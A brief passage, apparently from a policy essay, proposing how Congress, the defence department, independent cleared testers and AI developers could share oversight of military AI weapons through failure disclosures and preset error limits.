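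These limits can be combined so that each relies on what the people setting it know best. Congress could require developers to disclose known failures and require the department to set maximum error rates before it tests a weapon. Independent testers with security clearances could then report the results to Congress. The government would still decide whether to use force, and it would treat a company's warning as evidence to test, not as a veto. Developers would have more reason to give such warnings if doing so did not put their other government business at risk.
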